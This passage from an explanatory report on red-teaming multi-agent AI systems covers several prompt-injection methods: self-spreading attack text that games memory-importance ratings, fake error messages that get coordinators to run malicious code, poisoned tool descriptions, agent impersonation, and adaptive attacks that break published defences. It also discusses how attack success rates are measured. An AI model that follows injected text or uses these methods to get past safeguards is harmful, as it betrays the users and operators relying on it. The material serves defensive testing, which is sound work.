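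Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which agents talked in random pairs and kept memories of their conversations. They started with one agent infected with the attack text. The text reached all 10 agents in a small town after 4.7 turns on average, and all 50 in a large one after about 11. The spread depended on agents recalling the text from memory. A model rated how important each memory was, and agents recalled only the three memories with the best overall scores. The attack text included an instruction to give it the highest importance rating, which raised its rating from 1.94 to 10 out of 10. Without that instruction, agents recalled other memories instead, and the infection soon disappeared.

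The invented company's agents share a memory of past cases, so the same trick could make a hostile case appear whenever an agent searches for similar cases. A tester should check whether text inside a record can influence that record's ranking. Ranking by date and matching addresses, without a model, would remove this weakness.

### Misleading the coordinator

A coordinator relies on status reports to decide what happens next. If an agent reports an error, the coordinator looks for another way to finish the job. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, used this helpful behaviour for an attack:

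1. A user asks the system to open a file or web page.
2. The content imitates an error message which claims that the file can be read only by running it.
3. The reading agent passes this on as the result of its work.
4. The coordinator takes the error for a real one and asks the code-running agent to run the file.

The attack can work while every agent keeps to its role. The reading agent reports what it read, the coordinator solves a problem, and the code-running agent runs code. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its legitimate powers.

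Triedman and colleagues tested three frameworks, and in AutoGen they tried three ways of organising the agents. They changed the code-running agent so that it recorded the attack and stopped instead of running the attacker's program. The table shows how often attacks from a hostile web page succeeded. Most entries are based on 60 runs, with ten repeats for each combination of two user requests and three kinds of fake error.

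| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, coordinator with a task list | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, coordinator without a task list | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, fixed speaking order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper gives average success rates of 45% to 64% for the five systems, although a simple average of the rates it reports gives about 49% to 77%. Either way, the fake errors succeeded far more often than ordinary indirect injections, which worked in at most 1% of runs. That comparison used three published injection texts, so a fuzzer might have narrowed the gap by finding more effective ones.

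The models' refusals offered little protection, even though GPT-4o refused in 72% of runs and never ran the malicious code when users asked for it directly. In one AutoGen run, a coding agent refused to write the attacker's program, but the file-reading agent wrote a similar one with a warning not to execute it, and the code-running agent executed it anyway. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent wrote warnings into the code but reported success to the coordinator, which ordered the code to be run. A test that checked only whether the coding agent noticed the danger would have missed these failures.

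If the invented company added a coordinator, an intruder could try writing a log entry that looks like the record of a failed investigation, with a recommendation for immediate containment. The coordinator might then call the response agent before anyone had examined the evidence.

### Where along the relay an injection dies

If an attack fails, a test that records only the final action can't show which agent stopped it. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, solved this with a marker, a unique code inside the planted text. In their relay test, agent A reads a web page and saves a summary to a shared memory, and agent B reads the summary and sends a report. Software checks for the marker at four stages:

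1. Exposed: the marker appears in a tool result.
2. Persisted: agent A writes it to memory.
3. Relayed: agent B reads it from memory.
4. Executed: it appears in an outgoing tool call, such as a report.

Wang and Zhang carried out 950 runs in March and April 2026, including harmless controls. In the relay test, every model received the planted text. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 saved the marker in none of 40 runs, and GPT-5-mini saved it in 3 of 20. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek's chat model saved it every time, and the attack then ran to completion.

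Wang and Zhang conclude that the model that writes to memory largely determines whether the agents after it are safe. This fits the data, but a missing marker proves only that the exact code is gone. A good summary leaves out a strange code and an unrelated order, but it would probably keep a false statement that seems relevant, such as a claim that an administrator approved the login. A test for this would need to plant a false fact that a program can recognise in the summary even after rewording.

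Another test paired different models, with only three runs per pair. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the memory and Claude Haiku read it, the marker reached an outgoing report in two of the three runs. Wang and Zhang suggest that Claude filters what it writes but not what it reads. This is doubtful, because the Claude models never carried out the attack when they read poisoned memory in a separate test by Wang and Zhang. The scoring rule also counts the marker in any outgoing call, so Claude may have only quoted it in a legitimate report.

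The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on the channel an attack comes through. DeepSeek's model carried out none of 24 attacks that were already in its memory at the start, but all 8 that arrived in tool results, so testing only its memory would have missed the problem.

Of the attack experiments on inter-agent channels described here, only Wang and Zhang's dates from 2026. It doesn't repeat the earlier tests exactly, and newer models have since appeared. The results for the Claude models suggest that simple planted orders now often fail at the first hand-off, but they don't show whether fake errors and cover stories still work.

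### How likely is an attack to arrive?

Suppose an intruder's sentence has to travel from the triage agent through the investigation and repair agents to the response agent. That makes three hand-offs. If each passes the attack on with probability 0.8, and the hand-offs are independent, the attack arrives with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or about 0.51. An intruder who can make three independent attempts would get at least one through with probability 1 − 0.488³, or about 0.88. A longer chain therefore gives little protection against someone who can trigger a new alert with every failed login.

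Independence is a poor assumption if all four agents run the same model. For example, 80% of attack texts might get past this model every time and the other 20% never. Testing each hand-off separately would still show a pass rate of 80%, but the attack would reach the last agent with probability 0.8 instead of 0.51.

One agent's rewording can also change how the next agent responds. In Wang and Zhang's test with visible text added to a PDF, GPT-4o-mini read the marker from memory but never passed it on when another GPT-4o-mini agent had written the summary. It passed the marker on in all three runs when DeepSeek's model had written the summary. A likely reason is that DeepSeek's model copied the instruction word for word, while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it. The shared memory is another problem because it may let the attack skip some hand-offs.

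A tester can avoid the assumption by measuring how often the attack survives each hand-off, counting only runs where it survived the previous one. For a single route, multiplying these rates gives the true arrival rate for the texts tested. Testing each agent with a fresh copy of the original text does not give that rate, because later agents never receive the original.

### Attacks through protocols

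Agents and tools from different suppliers need a common protocol, which gives attackers more places to put text. The experiments above used message systems built into agent frameworks or test software, so their success rates may not apply to the attacks below.

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions in a tool description that a supplier provides through the Model Context Protocol. The instructions can affect the agent even if it never calls the poisoned tool, because it reads the descriptions before choosing a tool. For example, a unit converter's description could tell the agent to include case notes in every web search. A supplier could also add the instruction after the company has approved the tool.

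A fuzzer can mutate the description of one tool and check whether the agent uses its other tools differently. Ordinary software can compare each description with the approved version and block the tool if anything has changed. This comparison doesn't help if the approved version was already poisoned, so someone still has to read each description before it is approved.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 so that agents from different organisations can give each other tasks. Each agent publishes a card with its name, skills and address. An impostor can copy a trusted agent's name, or claim skills that make a coordinator choose it. Verifying the card's owner helps protect against copied names, but the owner of a genuine card can still lie about the agent's skills.

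An A2A task can involve many messages, linked by an identifier. If the receiving software accepts any message with the right identifier, an outsider who learns it could add requests to someone else's task. The software should check that the sender belongs to the task. A legitimate partner can also abuse a session, for instance by asking innocent-looking follow-up questions whose answers gradually reveal a confidential case.

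To fuzz a message format, a tester records valid messages and changes one thing at a time:

- Remove a required field, or include it twice with different values.
- Change the sender's name but leave everything else alone.
- Send an old message again, or move it to another task.
- Report a task as finished before it has started.
- Put a long text where the format expects a short code.

Repeated fields are easy to overlook. If a message gives two sender names, and one program checks the first while another uses the second, the message can pass the check under a false identity. The receiving software should reject all these malformed messages before a model reads them, so testers can run thousands of cases without paying for model calls. They can then use a fuzzer like those described earlier to vary the wording of messages that have a valid format.

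### Covering the interactions between agents

A tester also needs to know which exchanges between agents the tests have reached. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this in tests for ordinary faults. Its fuzzer reads a system's source code, and a language model lists what each agent should do and the orders in which the agents may act. The fuzzer then varies the agents' models and settings and, where the design allows, their starting order. It favours changes that lead to new behaviour or a new order. Two more models check the logs for failures.

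Across 16 open-source AutoGen applications, FLARE covered an average of 96.9% of the orders in which agents may act, compared with 87.4% for the best of three older fuzzers. The gap was only about one percentage point for coverage of individual agents' behaviour. In one application, FLARE found that an agent could never end the job because the settings did not let it act twice in a row.

FLARE found 61 failures in total, made up of 56 behavioural failures and 5 crashes. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives 61 behavioural failures plus 5 crashes, but its detailed results add up to 56 behavioural failures. The older fuzzers found only crashes, between two and six each, because they could not recognise behavioural failures.

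Full coverage is also easy to reach in some of these applications. Those with a fixed order have only one permitted path, and even the largest had about 550 lines of code.

FLARE looks for mistakes in normal operation, so its coverage is not evidence that a system resists attacks. A security tester could reuse its list of permitted call orders as an oracle. If a fake error makes the coordinator call the response agent too early, that order will not be on the list. The oracle would miss an attack that calls the agents in the normal order, from triage to response, so the tester would also have to check what the messages contain.

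### Which defences protect the channel?

A digital signature lets the receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it since. The sender's software calculates the signature from the message and a secret key. The signed part should include the recipient, the time and the task number, because otherwise an attacker can reuse an old message. Signatures would stop an Agent-in-the-Middle attack if the attacker is on the network and has no key.

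Signatures don't help when the genuine sender is compromised. Suppose the triage agent copies an intruder's sentence into its summary. Its software signs the summary because the triage agent wrote it, and the investigation agent finds a valid signature. The signature proves where the summary came from, but not whether its claims are true or who first made them. For the same reason, signatures would not have stopped the attacks by Lupinacci and colleagues, Lee and Tiwari, or Triedman and colleagues, in which every message came from its stated sender.

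Fixed message formats limit what an attacker can pass from one agent to another. If the triage agent could send only an alert number, a verdict from a short list, and references to log entries, its messages could not carry a self-copying text. The tool's software could report errors as codes, so that words inside a file could not pass for a real error. This would be a good defence against Triedman and colleagues' attack. The triage agent might still choose the wrong verdict, as gpt-4o-mini often did with prepared answers in Pandey and Bhujang's test. A strict format also leaves out details that an investigator may need, so the investigation agent should fetch the original log entries and treat them as hostile.

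Provenance labels tell the receiving agent where a text came from. Lee and Tiwari put the sending agent's name in front of each message, but this alone reduced attack success by only 5%. Marking agents' text with a special symbol stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded once they rewrote the attack text to disguise the symbol. Using the name and the symbol together stopped all attacks. Using the name with an instruction never to change the user's request let 3% through. The attacks were hand-written, and Lee and Tiwari warn that automatically generated ones may get past such defences.

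A model can ignore a label that marks text as untrusted, but software can enforce the label by refusing any privileged action whose arguments come from an untrusted source. For this to work, the label must be passed along at each hand-off between agents. If the triage agent reads an intruder's text, its whole summary should be labeled untrusted, because software can't reliably tell which words the text influenced. Soon nearly every report has this label, and the response agent can do very little unless it gets its arguments from a trusted source.

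A defence that works as designed can still be useless if it is in the wrong place. Wang and Zhang tried a detector that examined the agent's outgoing requests, but the attacks arrived in incoming results. They blame such mismatches for the failure of all their defences in the relay test with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek's model. But a mismatch doesn't explain why a keyword filter on memory writes failed in that test, since the attack had to pass through it. The same filter stopped all 12 attacks in the PDF test, so it may have failed in the relay test because the attack was worded differently.

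Limiting which agents each agent can call removes some attack routes. For example, the triage agent doesn't need to contact the response agent, so that call can be blocked. But a fixed speaking order is not enough if it includes an agent with dangerous tools. The fake-error attacks on AutoGen succeeded in 60% to 100% of runs despite its fixed order, because the code-running agent still got its turn.

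The company should therefore also limit what each call can do. The investigation agent could ask the response agent to act on an alert without supplying an address. Ordinary software would then take the address from the monitoring system's record and check it against the customer list. A hijacked investigation agent could still choose the wrong alert, but it could not name an important customer as the target.

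## What does an attack success rate tell you?

An attack success rate can be a percentage of attempts, scenarios or attackers, so the same test can produce very different rates. Suppose the invented company hires three testers to attack its agents. Each tester makes ten attempts at each of four goals, for a total of 120.

| Goal | Tester A | Tester B | Tester C | All testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
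| Close a real alert | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 11 of 30 |
| Hide evidence | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 30 |
| Send case notes to an outsider | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 30 |
| Block an important customer | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 30 |

At least five success rates follow from this table:

- Per attempt: 12 of 120 attempts succeeded, or 10%.
- Per scenario within 10 attempts: 3 of the 12 combinations of tester and goal had a success, or 25%.
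- Per scenario within 30 attempts: the testers together reached 2 of 4 goals, or 50%.
- Per attacker: 2 of 3 testers reached at least one goal, or 67%.
- Worst scenario: 11 of 30 attempts to close an alert succeeded, or 37%.

Both figures are correct, so a vendor could advertise the 10% and a critic could quote the 67%. The company should care most about the worst scenario and the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, because an intruder can try many times and needs only one weak point.

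Published rates differ in the same way. About 3.5% of attempts in Gray Swan's 2025 challenge succeeded, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports success rates near 100% on a benchmark built from the challenge's data. The benchmark rate is higher because it builds on what participants learned in the challenge, while the 3.5% counts all their failed attempts.

One attack can look much better than another because their success rates were measured differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a study of jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to answer harmful requests it should refuse. The study reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for an older one. But it collected 392 answers to each request with its own method and picked the most promising, while it collected only one with the older method.

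### The chance of at least one success

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If k attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

GPT-Red's direct injections still succeed against GPT-5.6 at a rate of p = 0.05%. If attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.9995^1000, or about 39%, after 1,000 attempts and about 99% after 10,000. A script that fails one login every nine seconds would make nearly 10,000 attempts in a day.

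Real attempts are rarely independent. If a certain text never works on a model, sending it again achieves nothing. A company may also notice the attempts and block the attacker. In both cases, the formula overestimates the attacker's chance of success. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

The formula is also wrong when p is an average over easy and hard scenarios. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US standards institute NIST, gives an early example. CAISI tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo. It tried attacks with five goals, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, and repeated each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% within 25. If every goal had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, the rate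 within 25 attempts would have been almost exactly 100%, so some goals must have been much harder than others.

Later tests show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, gives newer results. These come from a successor to the 2025 arena, which Gray Swan built with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The successor has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models.

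| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% within 25 | Almost 100% |
| The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The formula overestimates every result, by the most for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts. By then the attacks have probably succeeded in most of the easy scenarios, so further attempts are mainly on the hard ones.

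Anthropic ran the newest comparison and helped build the benchmark, so an outside test would be more convincing. Anthropic tested the Claude models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had some.

### Predicting a long attack from a short test

Few testers can run thousands of attempts per scenario. They can instead estimate p separately for each scenario, apply the formula to each estimate, and average the results. This tends to underestimate the risk, although it avoids treating all scenarios as equally hard.

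The shortcut is unreliable for scenarios with no successes in the short test. An attack with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row, in which case the shortcut treats the scenario as unbreakable. An attacker with 1,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this error with jailbreaks in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They used 100 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests to predict how many requests would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the shortcut's predictions were off by 12.04 percentage points on average and were never too high. Their own method was off by 1.66 points.

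Feng and colleagues assume that the chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. This leads to the approximation

rate within N = 1 − (1 − rate within n) × (n ÷ N)^a

where n is the number of attempts in the short test, N is the number to predict, and a is a value fitted to the test results. It is smaller when more scenarios are very hard. If 60% of scenarios fail within 100 attempts and a is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%.

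The method needs testing on agents before anyone relies on it to assess them. It assumes that an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed in every scenario, but ordinary software can make some actions impossible.

A short test can also rank attacks wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters and capitals succeeded less often on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attacks, but overtook it within 15 attempts. Within 1,000 attempts, the random changes succeeded on 92.6% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%, according to one of the two judges. A company that tested only one attempt per request might choose defences against the attack that succeeds less often over many attempts.

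### When no attack succeeds

A test with no successes does not show that the success rate is zero. The usual upper 95% bound is the success rate at which n independent attempts would all fail with probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, this gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failed attempts, the bound is 1%. Showing that a rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 attempts without a success.

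For very small tests, the exact equation is better than 3 ÷ n. Nguyen tested his firewall check in eight scenarios, and no attack succeeded. The exact bound for eight attempts is 31%.

The bound also depends on whether n counts attempts or scenarios. Anthropic tested Opus 5 with its strongest safeguards on in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts in each, and no attack succeeded. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent gives an upper bound of about 0.2% per attempt. But attempts in the same scenario have a lot in common, so it is safer to count scenarios, which gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios in which an attacker would succeed within ten attempts.

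These bounds allow for bad luck with the same kinds of attack, but not for attacks that nobody tried. In CAISI's test, the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. Repeating the old attack thousands of times would have made the 11% estimate more precise without showing that a much stronger attack was possible. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, so the attackers didn't need to know the exact setting in advance.

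### Successes that cluster in one scenario

An average attack success rate can be misleading, as Anthropic's results for agents that operate a desktop computer show. Shade, an automated red-teaming tool from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with thinking switched on, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800. All of these successes came from one scenario, where the rate was therefore about 7.5%. If the rate had been 0.54% in every scenario, about nine of the 14 would have had at least one success.

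A standard correction for clustering estimates how many independent attempts would give the same amount of information:

independent attempts = attempts ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of attempts per scenario, and r measures how alike the results within a scenario are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. For the desktop test, r is about 0.07, so the 2,800 attempts give about as much information as 190 independent ones. Adding scenarios would improve the estimate much more than adding attempts to the same 14. With one scenario broken out of 14, the true share of breakable scenarios could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1% to about a third.

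The success rate per attempt and the number of scenarios with a successful attack can change in opposite directions. In a coding test with 40 scenarios, Anthropic added probes, which check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. For Claude Mythos 5, the success rate per attempt fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 8 to 11. Both changes are small enough to be chance, so the probes probably didn't make the model more vulnerable. But a company that published only one measure could report either progress or decline, depending on which it chose.

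### Repeated runs at the same settings

How much a model's answers vary between identical runs depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in its choice of words.

Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful requests 49 times at each of 49 settings on two Llama 2 models. At most settings, about 20% of single attempts succeeded. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature, even where the single-attempt rate hardly changed. Higher temperature made some easy requests succeed less reliably, but it also gave some requests that had failed at lower temperatures a small chance of success on each attempt, which made at least one success more likely over many attempts.

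Plain repetition can therefore rival a sophisticated attack. In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated harmful requests 50 times at a high temperature without any jailbreak. The smaller Llama 2 model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on this model, though a different judge scored the answers. Anyone who proposes a new attack should show that it beats repetition with the same number of attempts.

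*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which counts an attack as successful only if all k attempts work. If a text works half the time, then in five independent attempts it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once but a 3% chance of succeeding every time. The chance of at least one success matters for an intruder who can keep trying. The stricter measure is more relevant for an intruder who needs the same attack to work on several alerts from one intrusion, since even one alert left open could expose them.

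### Many texts, one attack

Many successful texts can rely on only a few ideas. In the 2025 arena, one participant's 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios. If 900 of 1,000 successful texts use the same fake approval, a filter that recognises it will cut the count by 90%, but the other 100 will still work.

Removing exact duplicates doesn't solve this, because a model can reword a text endlessly. A tester can group texts by the claim or trick they depend on and report results for each group. It also helps to keep whole groups out of the defence's training data, much as OpenAI held back some attacks when it trained GPT-5.6.

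### Damage and useful work

In an attack success rate, a harmless email counts the same as a stolen database unless the tester separates them. The average rate in CAISI's test was 57%, which doesn't show how success and potential damage varied by goal. Attacks often got the agent to run a malicious program, which could open the way to many further attacks. They succeeded less often at the more complicated goal of stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom, but this would do far more damage than a harmless email.

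Testers should report the success rate for each attack goal separately, with the number of records or machines affected and whether staff could undo the harm. Loss estimates are usually too rough to justify multiplying them by success rates to get a single number.

Some supposed attacker goals may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests that a jailbreak study had listed as forbidden political uses of AI. Only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline and two were allowed. Answering the two allowed requests would still count as a successful attack in that study.

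A defence can also score well by stopping the agent from working, as the injection detector tested on AgentDojo partly did. This matters most in security work, because the intruder may want the agent to stop. If a suspicious login name makes the triage agent abandon an alert, the defence passes a hijacking test even though the intruder goes unnoticed. The tester should count abandoned alerts separately and check how many the agent would have handled correctly without the attack.

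### Errors in scoring

An imperfect judge can make equally secure agents look different. The expected reported rate is

true rate × share of successes detected + (1 − true rate) × share of failures wrongly counted as successes

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks on each of two models succeed, and the judge classifies 80% of attacks correctly for both. For the first model, the judge detects 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of failed ones as successes, so the reported success rate is 60%. For the second, it detects 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones, so the reported rate is 46%.

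False alarms matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If the true success rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, the reported rate will be about 1.1%, and most of the recorded successes will be mistakes. Someone should therefore read every recorded success in such a test.

### What a reported rate needs

Readers can rarely repair an unclear rate afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the published records were not detailed enough to recalculate the results. Before anyone compares two studies, each should state:

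- the model, the surrounding software, the agent's tools and permissions, all settings, and the date of the test;
- what the attacker controlled, what they could see, and whether they knew the defence;
- where the attack texts came from, whether anyone adapted them to this agent, and how many different tricks they used;
- the attacker's goals, the number of scenarios and how the testers chose them;
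- the number of attempts per scenario, and whether the attacker could learn from one attempt to the next;
- whether the rate counts single attempts, at least one success in k attempts, or success in all k;
- what counted as a success, who or what judged it, and how often the judge was wrong for each model and type of attack;
- the number of successes and attempts in each scenario, with a margin of error that allows for clustering;
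- the damage that each goal would cause;
- how much useful work the agent completed with and without an attack, and how often the defence stopped a harmless task.

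## Which defences hold when the attacker adapts?

Most defences against prompt injection stop the attacks their designers tested. An attacker who learns how a defence works can keep trying new attacks, so a low success rate for old ones is weak evidence of security.

### Why old attacks make a defence look good

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, describe a defence for an agent that summarises text. It puts the text between two markers and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker who knows the markers can write a fake closing marker, and the model may take whatever follows for the developer's own instructions. The defence therefore picks a new pair of markers at random for every request. If the list has n pairs, an attack succeeds with probability

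P = 1/n + (n − 1)/n × q

where q is the average chance that an attack works even though the attacker guessed the wrong markers. With 100 pairs and a q of 5%, P is 5.95%. In a test with 1,200 attack texts, between 1.8% and 8.2% succeeded, depending on the model.

The weak point is q, because it depends on the attacks as well as the markers. The team used a genetic algorithm to find markers that resisted variants of the 20 strongest attacks in its collection, so those markers should do well against that collection. But a cover story doesn't need to break out of the markers. If an attacker finds one that works 60% of the time, P is about 60%, and a longer list of markers won't help.

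Tests that give the attacker only one try have a similar problem. In Jain, Hartmann and Li's *Adaptive Adversaries*, a language model attacked over several rounds and changed its approach after each reply. Its first message succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases, so a test that stopped there would have found almost no weaknesses.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences with methods that they adapted to each one. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten deal with prompt injection. The 12 defences work in four ways:

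- Prompting. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and RPO adds a specially optimised passage to the prompt.
- Training. StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and Circuit Breakers train the model on examples of attacks.
- Filtering. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor classify text as safe or unsafe.
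- Secret checks. Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

The team used four attack methods. In each, the attacker proposes a text, scores the defended system's response, and uses the best attempts to improve the next ones.

- Gradient attacks use the model's weights to calculate which words to replace. The team tried this only on RPO and considers it unreliable.
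- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model, which gets five rounds of feedback in each session.
- The search method has a language model rewrite earlier texts while a second model scores the results from 1 to 10. It keeps good texts of different lengths and kinds, so that it doesn't settle on one idea too soon, and it stops after 800 attempts.
- More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

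The table gives results for the search method on AgentDojo. The fixed attack uses AgentDojo's standard text. The search counts as successful in a scenario if at least one of its attempts worked.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
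| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who tested only with that attack could have reported a perfect score for any of these defences on that model.

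The remaining defences did no better. The search raised attack success against Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo from the originally reported 2% to 96%. Reinforcement learning bypassed StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case, and attacks on the two jailbreak defences succeeded 96% to 100% of the time.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of adaptation, because the fixed attack was a single text while the search had up to 800 attempts. But the search rarely needed that many. Successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro typically took 13 to 46 attempts, depending on the defence.

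Nasr and colleagues also slightly overstate their case in concluding that prompting defences add no robustness. With GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47% of scenarios, which is still a serious problem. The true benefit may be smaller, because results vary a lot between searches and they expect a larger search budget to break GPT-5 Mini more often.

People were the strongest attackers. In the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attempted, the participants together succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

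Some of the defences' designers accept that adaptive attacks are a problem. Schulhoff, who described prompt sandwiching, and Sitawarin, who helped create StruQ, both co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*. Chen and Wagner, who worked on StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, later developed a replacement with two colleagues. In *SecOPD* (2026), they report that the trained attacker PISmith succeeded 94.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% against the new defence. The two defences had performed almost equally well on AgentDojo, with attack success rates of 5.5% and 4.7% respectively.

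An earlier study by another team had similar results. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues got past all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

### Training the model on attacks

Developers can collect successful attacks and train the model to ignore them. This adds little or no delay when the agent runs, and the model can still use the harmless parts of a document. But the model may learn to recognise only the attacks it was trained on.

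*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on a larger collection of attack texts gives better protection. RL-Hammer and PISmith, the two trained attackers described earlier, attacked the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working texts, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with one set of fixed texts and two search methods, each with about 250 attempts per task.

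The most effective of these attacks hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of 40 test tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's collection in 27.5%. The tasks were unusually hard to defend because, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the team chose ones where simple attacks had already worked against the unprotected model.

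He, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a second training method, in which the model imitates its own behaviour from runs without an attack. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most effective attack hijacked. The last column gives the results for a new attacker, PIPETTE-Red, which earns a reward for finding new techniques.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
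|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four set-ups, but in two of those three the results differed by only one or two tasks. For Llama, the two collections were also almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 texts). The evidence that a larger collection can be worse therefore comes almost entirely from the first row, so the safer conclusion is that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence.

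The case for varied attacks is stronger, because PIPETTE-Red's collection gave the best result in every row. It works as follows:

1. When an attack succeeds, a language model describes how the text redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. An algorithm looks for a small set of techniques that can be combined to reproduce all the descriptions. He, Wang and colleagues call this set a dictionary.
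3. A grading model rates how fully the dictionary explains each new attack, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).
4. The attacker earns a bonus for attacks that work and that the dictionary does not yet explain.
5. The software regularly adds new techniques to the dictionary, so that repeating them no longer earns much.

The bonus is

bonus = success × (1 − explained)

where success is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. A working attack that the dictionary explains at 0.9 earns 0.1, even if its wording is completely new. One that it explains at 0.2 earns 0.8. RL-Hammer and PISmith could earn their bonuses for variety just by rephrasing the same trick.

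PIPETTE-Red also had the most texts for both models (8,299 and 2,112), so variety may not explain the whole improvement. Nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement.

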